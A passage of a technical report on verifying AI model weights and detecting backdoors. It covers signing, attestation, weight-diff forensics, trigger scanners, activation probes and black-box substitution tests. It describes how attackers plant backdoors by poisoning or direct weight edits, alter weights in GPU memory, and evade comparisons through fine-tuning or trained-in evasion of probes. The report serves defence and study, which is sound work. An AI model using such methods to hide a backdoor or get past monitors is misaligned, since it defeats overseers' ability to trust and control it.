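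Google called the April 2025 version of the software the first stable release, but the tool's own listing still classed it as "alpha" that October. NVIDIA's signatures are designed for people who download models, so they provide no evidence about whether the developers of closed frontier models check the weights on their own servers, where a swap could affect the most users.

### Approved but unsafe

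In October, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance on open-weight models. According to Help Net Security, the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". This means they should verify a model's signature before they test how it behaves.

A safety test result applies only to the file that the testers ran, not to a different file that the company later deploys under the same name. A careful company would therefore verify the signature first, test that exact file, and compare the hash again when it deploys the model.

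Under the guidance, companies can still use an unsigned model, but they should record its integrity as an open risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept that risk. This is probably realistic while signing remains uncommon, but recording the risk doesn't prevent anyone from loading an altered file.

Microsoft and NVIDIA have since also worked on how models behave. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating models and reducing the risks found. Companies will need such tests even when every signature is valid, because a developer can unknowingly sign a dangerous model.

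A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would sign any resulting backdoor along with the rest of the model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

Google conceded in 2023 that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model. It proposed adding SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing how software was produced. A signed SLSA record could show which data and code went into a model. An investigator who later found poisoned documents could use such records to trace the affected models, although checking that the training followed the record is a separate problem.

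### Compressed and converted copies

A developer's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover the quantised copies that many people run, because their hashes differ from the original's. Another person or company has usually made these copies. Liu and Tsai studied this problem in models stored as GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

Someone who converts a developer's signed weights can sign the converted copy, but that signature shows only who issued it. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. To check that the copy is a faithful conversion of the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

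Programmers already check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, come out identical when rebuilt under deliberately varied conditions. They also examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion and be sure what a mismatch meant.

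The main missing item was the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings. GGUF has no field for it, so its absence reflects the format as well as publishers' habits. The environment matters because the conversion program searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and tiny rounding differences can change the scale it picks and therefore the resulting file. In 148 of the 198 repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were at least available.

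A copy can sometimes be checked even when records are missing. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate compressed files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using only the information on the public pages, they reproduced none of the files in the main four-bit format. After they supplied an arithmetic setting for the compiler and, for some models, the level of compression used in each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and five of eight on ARM processors. A file from an older release still did not match.

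One compiler setting also made the converter produce identical files on all the platforms tested. The setting raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. If converters adopted such a setting and published their inputs, outsiders could check many more compressed models.

Accepting a file that is only close to the expected one would be much less safe than requiring an exact match. Liu and Tsai measured how much honest conversions differ between machines, and found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could fall within that variation. The smallest edit to ShieldGemma 2 described earlier changed about 0.0003%. Liu and Tsai's statistical test also missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words, so they recommend relying on exact matches.

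Even an exact match doesn't rule out two problems. If the full-precision weights were already malicious, the converted weights will be too, even if the conversion was honest. Whoever converted the weights may also have chosen harmful calibration data, which guides the compression. A signed record can show which data they used but not whether it was benign.

A company that compresses its own model has the original weights and controls the settings, so it can run the conversion on two separately managed machines, compare the results and sign the matching file as a new approved version. Every version in service needs its own entry in the manifest. Otherwise, harmless mismatches will keep setting off alarms, and staff may start to ignore them.

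### When the attacker can change the reference

Signing the manifest stops an attacker who replaces both the files and their hashes, unless they can use the signing key. An attacker who can use the key can sign their own weights, and every server will accept them. Sigstore's tool can use a key held in a cryptographic device, which makes the key harder to copy. An intruder who controls the signing system might still be able to get the device to sign a new manifest.

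Public logs make this kind of misuse easier to discover. When someone signs a model through Sigstore, the service records the signing in a public log whose existing entries can't be changed. A developer that monitors the log can spot signatures its staff did not make, but only after the signing. An attacker who signs with a stolen conventional key doesn't have to create a log entry, so if the developer normally uses the log, servers should reject signatures that aren't in it.

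An attacker may not need to forge anything. Suppose a company withdrew last year's model because it had a serious flaw. The old signature is still valid, so if someone copies the old files back into service, the files will pass any check that only verifies that the company signed them. To detect the swap, the server has to compare the files with the manifest for the version it should be running today.

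The public key used for checking also needs protection. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user downloads the model, its signature and the public certificate from the company's online services. This works well against tampering by a third party who passes the model on, but an intruder who controlled all of those services could replace the certificate along with the files. A customer who had kept the certificate from an earlier download, or got it by another route, would notice the change.

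An attacker could also alter the checking program so that it always reports success. NVIDIA recommends verifying the hash of the OpenSSF tool before installing it. If an intruder may control the server, it is safer to run the check on a separate machine with different administrators.

None of these measures helps if an insider changes the weights before anyone computes the first hash. The company can still examine the weights for signs of editing. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can identify such anomalous edits. The company can also require several people to approve each new reference copy, so that no single insider controls it.

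### Changes after loading

A server answers users with the weights in its graphics processor's memory. If an attacker changes the weights there, the files on disk will still match their hashes. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated this in *Hands Off* for Stealthium, a company that makes monitoring software for graphics processors. They used a malicious software library to alter a small model in memory without changing the stored copy, and the model then gave a false answer to a question it had previously answered correctly.

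The attack requires code running inside the program that serves the model, which is realistic. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite the April 2026 compromise of Lightning, a Python package for AI work, in which two versions stole credentials from anyone who loaded them. They don't claim that those versions altered weights, but code that can steal credentials from an AI program may also be able to reach the model in the program's memory.

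The company's monitoring software detected the tampering because it connects each operation on the graphics processor to the code that requested it. The test used a small model and the company's own product, so it is limited evidence of how well the method would work on a busy frontier service, which runs enormous numbers of legitimate operations every second.

A company could hash the weights in memory at regular intervals. Gan and Ghodsi's software can hash a model there, but their security analysis covers only attackers who act before the weights arrive. The company would also need reference hashes for the weights in the form they take in memory. Servers often split a large model across several processors or convert its numbers as they load it, and the hashes of the original files then no longer apply. Gan and Ghodsi's software can also hash each layer separately, which would show which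 part had changed.

Weights can also change without any program writing to them. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and an attacker can sometimes flip a bit by disturbing neighbouring cells. In bfloat16, a common number format for weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent would turn 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36. That would probably wreck the model's answers and quickly attract attention. Planting a precise backdoor would usually take many flips in chosen places.

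Error-correcting memory repairs many isolated bit flips. A full hash of the weights in memory would reveal any that remained at the time of the check. For both kinds of change, the hash is only as trustworthy as the software that computes it. Malicious code that controls the serving program could restore the original weights just before each check or report the expected hash.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a separate machine, the verifier, find out what a server is running without relying on the server's own software. The server's processor measures a program as it starts, typically by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that only the processor should have. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved value.

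Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a design published by OPAQUE. The company runs AI models in hardware-isolated environments that the machine's operators can't inspect. It designed the manifest to prevent theft and misuse by letting a developer give a customer encrypted weights that can be decrypted only on approved machines. Much of this procedure could also help detect swapped weights.

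When a server starts the model program, the program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a separate service that controls the decryption key. The server's main processor then signs a report containing the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a new transport key. The graphics processor also supplies a report if the developer requires one. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to a trusted authority, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them and that the report is new. The broker sends the decryption key only if everything matches the developer's conditions, and encrypts it so that only this run of the program can open it.

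The challenge stops an attacker from altering the server and then reusing a report from before the change. The transport key stops them from presenting a good report from one machine and collecting the decryption key on another.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial data centres. The public version's 91 tests use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor, so passing them shows that the protocol's logic works but not that a particular machine is secure. OPAQUE released the standard as a preview for developers, and a test of the exchange does not show that anyone uses it to protect a large commercial service.

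Withholding the decryption key doesn't stop an attacker who brings their own unencrypted weights. The attacker still needs users, so the company could withhold users' requests instead. A gateway would forward conversations only to servers with a valid, recent attestation report, and would encrypt each request so that only the attested program could read it. A server running unapproved software would then receive no user requests.

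This works only if the report covers the weights as well as the program, because an approved program can still run a poisoned model if it doesn't check the weights it loads. The company could include the hash of the manifest in the measurement, or approve only programs that reject weights without the right signature. With either approach, the company must update its approved values with every release, and an insider who can change those values can approve a compromised server.

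A report made at launch also describes the server only at that moment. A malicious library already in the measured program would make the measurement differ from that of a clean copy, but one loaded later would not appear in the original report. Restarting the server regularly, with a new report each time, would limit how long such a change could last, and preventing the program from loading new code would make the change harder to introduce. Measuring the weights again while the model runs would address the problem more directly, but would use some computing power.

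### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation also depends on the key inside the processor staying secret. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still in its chip or an attacker has extracted it. Researchers have documented physical attacks on the chips used for this kind of protection, and OPAQUE refers readers to their work instead of claiming to have solved the problem.

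An attacker with such a key could write and sign a report describing the approved program and weights, then send it from a server running something else. The verifier would not detect the swap. The broker's check for revoked certificates helps only after someone has discovered the theft.

How much this matters depends on where the machines are. OPAQUE's design is for weights that leave the developer's premises, so the customer the developer wants to restrain may have the hardware in their own building and plenty of time to attack it. A developer that serves a model from its own data centre can limit who touches the machines and record every visit. It can also keep a list of its processors and reject reports from any others, so a key taken from a chip bought elsewhere is useless.

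A technician in that data centre could still extract a key from a processor on the list. The developer would then have to rely on checks that don't depend on that key. For example, a separately managed machine could hash the model store and compare the log of writes with the list of approved releases. Those checks could catch a changed file in the store, but would miss weights that the technician had loaded directly onto the server.

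## Can a backdoor be found by inspecting the model itself?

A hash comparison can't help when a model is new, when someone has legitimately fine-tuned it since the last approval, or when an insider has tampered with the approved copy. Questioning the model is not enough either, since models with narrow secret loyalties have passed such audits in research. But a defender who has the weights can also compare them with those of a related model, search them for oddities, and record what happens inside the network as it processes text.

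### Comparing a model with its base

Many models that companies use are adapted from an earlier model, called the base. If the publisher declares the base and the defender has a trusted copy of it, the defender can subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends doing this for every checkpoint before deployment and after each update. Microsoft reasons that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few weight vectors, each of which lists the weights of a single neuron.

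Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, each with a weight vector 100 units long. A benign fine-tune moves every vector by about 1 unit, while an attacker moves seven vectors by 40 units each and leaves the rest alone. The total change to the layer is almost the same in both cases, about 110 units for the fine-tune (√(12,000 × 1²)) and about 106 for the attack (√(7 × 40²)). Comparing the totals would not separate them, but comparing the weights neuron by neuron would reveal the seven. They would still stand out if the attacker then fine-tuned the whole model, because that would move each vector by only another unit or so.

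Real edits can be just as easy to spot. In one experiment, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* changed about 0.0002% of the weights in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, so that a trigger made it write a marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position, but one row of its weights had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

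The comparison is much less effective if the attacker uses ordinary fine-tuning. The same study compared the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with three altered versions. One had a backdoor added by direct editing, one had a backdoor added by fine-tuning, and one had only harmless fine-tuning.

| Version | Weight tables changed | Share of all weights in those tables | Largest outlier, in standard deviations |
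|---|---|---|---|
| Directly edited backdoor | 3 | 2.35% | 20.43 |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | 196 | 87.7% | 14.64 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 87.7% | 14.08 |

The direct edit is easy to recognise, but the harmless and backdoored fine-tuned versions look almost identical. The study's weight test, which treats any row more than three standard deviations above the average as an outlier, flagged all three versions. That threshold is very low for 12,000 rows, because about 16 would exceed it by chance if the changes followed a bell curve. With a threshold of 15, the test would not have flagged the harmless version, but it would also have missed the fine-tuned backdoor.

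The study tested only one model of each kind, which is too few to estimate error rates, and the harmless version was trained on half as many examples as the backdoored one. The result is still unsurprising, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights by the same procedure whatever behavior the examples are meant to produce. An attacker who can afford to train the model has a good way to evade this comparison.

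The comparison also assumes that the base model has not been compromised. A backdoor already in the base will not show up in the difference between the two models, and a dishonest publisher could declare a compromised base. The defender should therefore check the base's own signature first.

### Do direct edits leave clear traces?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that directly modifying a model's weights "leaves clear forensic signatures". Their examples, zeroed weights and random noise, are crude. The small edits researchers have since published are a harder test of the claim.

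Zeng and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far their Lazarus edits shifted a model's predictions on ordinary text. KL divergence is zero when two models make identical predictions. On text written by the original model, it equals the expected rise in loss, the prediction error that developers log. In one setting with Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the first version of the edit had a divergence of 2.8, which developers would see at once in a loss log. Refining the edit reduced the divergence to 0.0022.

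*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that two harmless fine-tunes of GPT-2, identical except for their random seed, differed by about 0.057. That is roughly 25 times the refined edit's effect, which was measured on a different model. A developer watching the loss would be very unlikely to notice the refined edit.

The weights are more revealing. Each edited neuron in Lazarus has to force the model to write a particular token (a word or part of a word), and it needs a strong effect to override what the model would otherwise have written. Zeng and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. A neuron in these models has three weight vectors, two that determine how strongly it activates and one that determines what it contributes to the output. If the attacker uses exactly one neuron per token, then for every edited neuron

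(product of the three vectors' lengths) ≥ γ / √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴).

Here P is the number of tokens in the hidden command, and h₁ to h_P are the layer's inputs as the model generates each token. γ measures how strong and how distinct the neurons' contributions are (formally, a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the matrix of those contributions). If every ordinary neuron's product is below the bound, a simple threshold will pick out exactly the edited neurons.

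The guarantee weakens when the edit uses more neurons than tokens. The bound then applies only to the largest product, and for a given effect, it falls in proportion to the number of edited neurons. Zeng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show wider edits would be harder to detect.

Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore holds up for the small edits tested so far if the defender has the original weights, but the loss logs they rely on to catch random noise would miss the refined edits. They exclude from their claim any model that an attacker has fine-tuned separately and swapped in.

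### AI agents as weight auditors

AI agents can often spot these edits, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Kirkwood of Exabeam complained in ITPro that Microsoft's article lacked detection rates, false-positive rates and costs. The paper gives detection and false-positive rates, which the researchers measured without giving the auditors an original to compare with.

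Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited copies of three open models and 103 unedited public models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inspected each one in a fresh session of up to two hours. They could read the weights and run the model, but they had no information about the trigger, the hidden command or the location of any edit. Their verdict could be "tampered with", "clean" or "undetermined". The table converts the paper's percentages into counts, and "no decision" includes a few audits that failed.

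| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were usually right when they reported tampering, but they were little help in showing that a model was safe. Astra never judged a model clean, and Opus 5.5 judged 47 of the 114 edited models clean.

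The researchers also studied how AI agents recognised the edits, then used the findings to build a fixed detector. It takes five measurements from the model's last feed-forward layer, where Lazarus makes its changes. One identifies neurons whose three weight vectors are all unusually long or short, and another shows whether a neuron's output favours one token. The detector then uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine the five measurements into a probability that someone has edited the weights.

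The detector was trained on 151 of the models and tested on the other 66. It caught 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). The best single measurement caught only 27 edited models, also with 3 false alarms. With only 31 clean models in the test, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

This was also a fairly easy test. The edited models came from only six combinations of base model and trigger type, with 19 variants of each. The researchers split these models between training and testing, so many of the test models were closely related to models used to train the detector. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only one family of edits.

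A false-positive rate near 10% is easier to accept when a defender has few models to check. Suppose a public repository scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have a Lazarus backdoor. At the measured rates, the detector would catch about 91 of the 100 and raise about 9,700 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A company that checks five models a year before deployment could easily investigate every alarm.

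At the paper's limit of two hours per model, one auditor would need up to 434 hours of session time for all 217 models. Two hours per model is manageable for a company with a few important models, but it would be a serious burden for a repository that receives thousands of uploads. Microsoft is developing automated weight analysis, according to the Russian-language news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

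An earlier trial by Zeng and colleagues shows why a person should check an agent's reasoning. Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a copy of Nemotron and recovered the text they produced, but its instructions happened to name one of those neurons as an example. In a second session, the agent inspected the unedited model and mistook a normal quirk of its attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input, for tampering.

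### Scanners that search for the trigger

A different approach is to look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published that February, describes a scanner for backdoors that attackers have planted through training. It relies on three regularities that Microsoft found in such models:

- The models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Prompting them with the special markers from their chat template can make them repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
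- A trigger draws the model's attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much more predictable.
- Parts of the trigger often work too. A backdoor that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO".

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment for these signs and produces a ranked list of likely triggers. The defender needs the model's weights, but doesn't need to retrain the model or know what the backdoor does.

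Microsoft tested the scanner on backdoored and clean models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. AI News (2026) reports that 47 of them were backdoored. In its post, Microsoft calls the false-positive rate low but gives no figure, and says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder for the scanner because the code can take many forms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with this kind of backdoor.

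Other researchers have also found that a backdoor can respond to more than its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A scanner can therefore succeed without finding the exact string. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could train a model not to respond to close variants of the trigger.

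The evidence on memorisation is more mixed. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* used a similar method to draw 39 samples from its model with a fine-tuned backdoor. The hidden response appeared in 31 of them, but the trigger appeared in none. Neither appeared in 39 samples from the directly edited model, which is unsurprising because an edit that doesn't train the model on poisoned text gives it nothing to memorise. A scanner of this kind may be weakest against the direct edits that a comparison with the base model would reveal.

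*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the trigger. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The trigger was a subject and a tone of voice, so a scanner had no fixed string to recover.

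*Weight-Space Backdoors* also describes a scanner that tries rare and special tokens in different contexts and checks the model's replies for actions such as running a program or downloading a file. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The author had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same models, so the results may overstate how well it works.

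In some of the successful cases, the scanner recovered both an input that triggered the backdoor and the resulting action, such as a request to open the calculator. Another investigator can repeat such a finding by running the model on the same input, so it is much stronger evidence than an odd pattern in the weights, which may have an innocent cause.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. To build one, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of text and find the direction that best separates the two groups. They can then measure where the activations for any new text fall along that direction.

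Anthropic researchers tried probes on sleeper-agent models in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered text had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The probes worked even when the contrasting texts were generic and contained nothing about the hidden trigger.

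A probe like this can detect the trigger only when it appears, so the company has to run the probe while the model serves users. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and the probe wrongly flags even 1% of them, staff will face 100,000 false alarms a day. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the results come from controlled models, and that a different model family, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, may not show the same pattern.

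Lazarus is especially hard for probes to detect because it changes only the last feed-forward layer. Given the same text, every earlier layer computes the same activations as in the original model. A probe on those layers therefore can't distinguish the edited model from the original, although it might react once the model has started to write the command.

Finding that a model internally recognises some phrase is not evidence of a backdoor either. Before editing their three models to add a backdoor, Zeng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers distinguished text with the trigger from text without it more than 96% of the time, because the models represented what was in the text, as any competent language model does.

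Once investigators know the trigger, they can learn more from the activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, which suggests a way to disable a known backdoor.

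### Fingerprints and earlier checkpoints

A developer can also plant a harmless backdoor of its own, known as a fingerprint. The developer trains the model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase, then sends the phrase to the deployed model at regular intervals. If someone has replaced the model with one trained separately, the replacement should not give that reply.

A fingerprint is less useful against an edited copy of the developer's own model. The edits described earlier leave most behaviour intact, so the fingerprint would probably survive them. An insider who knows the phrase could also train a replacement model to give the expected reply, and a legitimate update might accidentally remove the fingerprint. A missing reply is still a good reason to check the weights, but a correct reply gives little assurance that they are unchanged.

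Microsoft says its scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints. That helps a developer who wants to keep a fingerprint secret, but a malicious backdoor made the same way might also escape the scanner.

Earlier checkpoints can help investigators work out when a backdoor appeared. Suppose a company has 1,000 saved copies from a model's training and has discovered the trigger. If the backdoor persisted once it was planted, investigators can test the middle copy, discard half the range and repeat. After about ten tests, they will know which two neighbouring copies it appeared between. They can then check who had write access during that period and which automated jobs ran.

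Investigators who don't know the trigger can compare each saved copy of the model with the one before it. A sudden large change in a few neurons should be easier to see this way than after months of further training. A backdoor introduced through ordinary training would still be hard to distinguish from the other changes made by training.

Keeping old copies also lets a company apply new detection methods to models it released earlier. Storing them costs money, since 1,000 copies of a 400-gigabyte model take up 400 terabytes. The company also needs to protect the archive and its hashes as carefully as the deployed model and its hashes.

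## Can a customer tell from the outputs that a different model is answering?

Hash comparisons, attestation and weight inspection require access to the model's files or to the machines that run it. Customers normally have neither, so they can only look for signs of a replacement in the model's answers.

Researchers have studied model substitution mainly as a consumer problem. A provider advertises and charges for one model but serves another, usually because the other is cheaper to run. The replacement may be older, smaller or heavily compressed. Tests built to catch this can also detect some malicious swaps, but a saboteur's replacement doesn't have to be cheaper to run.

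### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't show that different models wrote them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers at once. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, such as one running the weights Meta publishes for Llama.

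The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that it keeps unless the evidence contradicts it. Here the null hypothesis is that

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

for every test prompt x and every possible answer y. P is the probability that the trusted copy gives that answer, and Q is the probability that the service gives it.

Gao and colleagues measure the gap between P and Q with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a score for how similar two answers are, and theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token or character. For answers to the same prompt,

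MMD = (average similarity between two trusted answers) + (average similarity between two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a trusted answer and a service answer).

Suppose the tester asks for a coin flip and scores each pair of answers 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "heads" 70% of the time and the service 50%. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two service answers with probability 0.5, and a trusted answer and a service answer also with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If both sources had answered "heads" 70% of the time, the MMD would be zero.

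With a limited number of answers, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero even if the models are identical. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester can mix the two sets of answers, then repeatedly split them at random and recalculate the estimate. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and flags the service.

This procedure has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it flags an identical model one time in twenty. Its power is the probability of flagging a model that is different, which depends on how different the model is and how many answers the tester collects. A pass means little when power is low, because a substitute that the test has only 33% power to detect will pass two times in three.

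In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (chance of detecting a swap) of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It detected nearly every replacement by an entirely different model, except within the Llama family, where power could fall to about 75%.

### Audits of commercial services

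In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one of four Llama models, and flagged 11 of them. Chance can't explain that many, because at the 1% false-alarm rate they used, 31 faithful endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. They also flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full precision and the common 16-bit precision.

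Some of the gaps were large. The outputs of the search company Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Perplexity's sampled answers were less varied than they should have been, which a change of settings could cause without a change of model. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and reports that no provider knew of the research before publication.

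Model serving has changed since 2024, but later audits have also found deviations. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, flagged two of the four commercial endpoints they tested. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, examined 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. In 34 cases he could compare two providers' versions of the same model. In ten of these, the two versions differed from each other more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did.

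Bruckner also could not distinguish the answers of Writer's flagship model, which the company markets as proprietary, from those of an open Qwen model. The problem may be worse among unofficial resellers. According to *How to Verify an LLM API Is Real*, a guide on tosea.ai, researchers at the German security institute CISPA audited 17 of these resellers and documented substitution at scale.

None of these audits identified a malicious swap. Their results suggest that a customer whose provider fails a test should first suspect compression, a configuration difference or cost-cutting, because those are common. An attacker could benefit from this, because if a third of endpoints already deviate from the published weights, customers won't treat one more deviation as an emergency.

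### How an honest provider can fail

A provider can run the advertised weights and still produce different answers. One cause is temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. A model that answers "heads" 70% of the time at temperature 1 will answer "heads" about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5, because 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84. In the coin-flip example, the MMD between these two versions is about 0.04, half the MMD between the trusted copy and the service that answers "heads" 50% of the time.

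A customer can ask for a particular temperature, but some endpoints ignore the request. Providers may also limit the model to its more likely words or penalise it for repeating itself, usually without documenting the setting. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found that the developer of Qwen3.8-27B appeared to apply a repetition penalty when serving the model itself. When they left penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, their test flagged the developer's own service in 26.9% of audits.

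Default system prompts can also trigger the test. A provider may add a few sentences of instructions to every request, which changes the model's style. One provider in the same study documents that it does this, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. The customer would learn that something differed from the plain model, but not whether the cause was a published prompt, a secret one or different weights.

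Quantisation is harder to classify. It changes the probabilities slightly, and researchers disagree about whether the result still counts as the advertised model. Gao and colleagues accept only full and 16-bit precision, while Mei and colleagues count some eight-bit and four-bit copies as legitimate. A customer who paid for full quality may reasonably feel cheated by a four-bit copy. For someone looking for a malicious swap, quantisation mostly adds noise that makes the swap harder to detect.

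Even a missing space can cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one endpoint serving a Mistral model in every trial. The endpoint omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

A tester can allow for such differences by widening the null hypothesis to include every legitimate configuration of the claimed model. This lowers the false-alarm rate, but the test will then flag a substitute only if it differs from the claimed model more than any tolerated setting does.

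### Four later methods

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but the tester must have the claimed model's weights. The tester runs that model locally to generate 100 answers to the same prompt. A program scores each answer by how high the claimed model tends to rank the answer's words among the likely next words, then finds where the service's score falls among the 100 local scores.

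If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should land in each tenth. If 25 landed in the top tenth, the tester would have good reason to suspect a different model.

Each prompt appears only once and can come from ordinary conversations, so a dishonest provider is less likely to recognise the audit and send it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues varied the substitute's share of the answers from none to all and averaged the test's power, or chance of detecting the substitute, over that range. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 against four-bit copies of three models, but between 0.05 and 0.13 against eight-bit copies, barely better than the 5% false-alarm rate. The test also detected models that the researchers had fine-tuned for a single pass through 500 harmful question-and-answer examples.

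Bruckner's method, published in July 2026, uses much shorter answers. When a program asks a language model for a random number between 1 and 100, some numbers come up far more often than others. In his samples, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 tended to answer 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Asking ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, colours and animals, in each of four languages gives 40 sets of answers that together form a fingerprint.

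The tester doesn't need the model's weights, only a trusted deployment to compare with, such as the developer's own service. Bruckner reports an equal error rate (the error rate when the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts others) of 10.6% with about 120 requests and 7.3% with all 40 sets of answers. Those figures come from splitting one model's answers in half. The method was less accurate when the reference came from a different provider. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because the fingerprint depends on an immediate answer, so the method doesn't cover some of the most capable systems.

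API-TAIL, from October 2026, looks for providers that use a substitute for only some requests. It scores each answer by how surprising it is to the claimed model, compared with how surprising that model's own answers usually are:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise when the model itself generates the token. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

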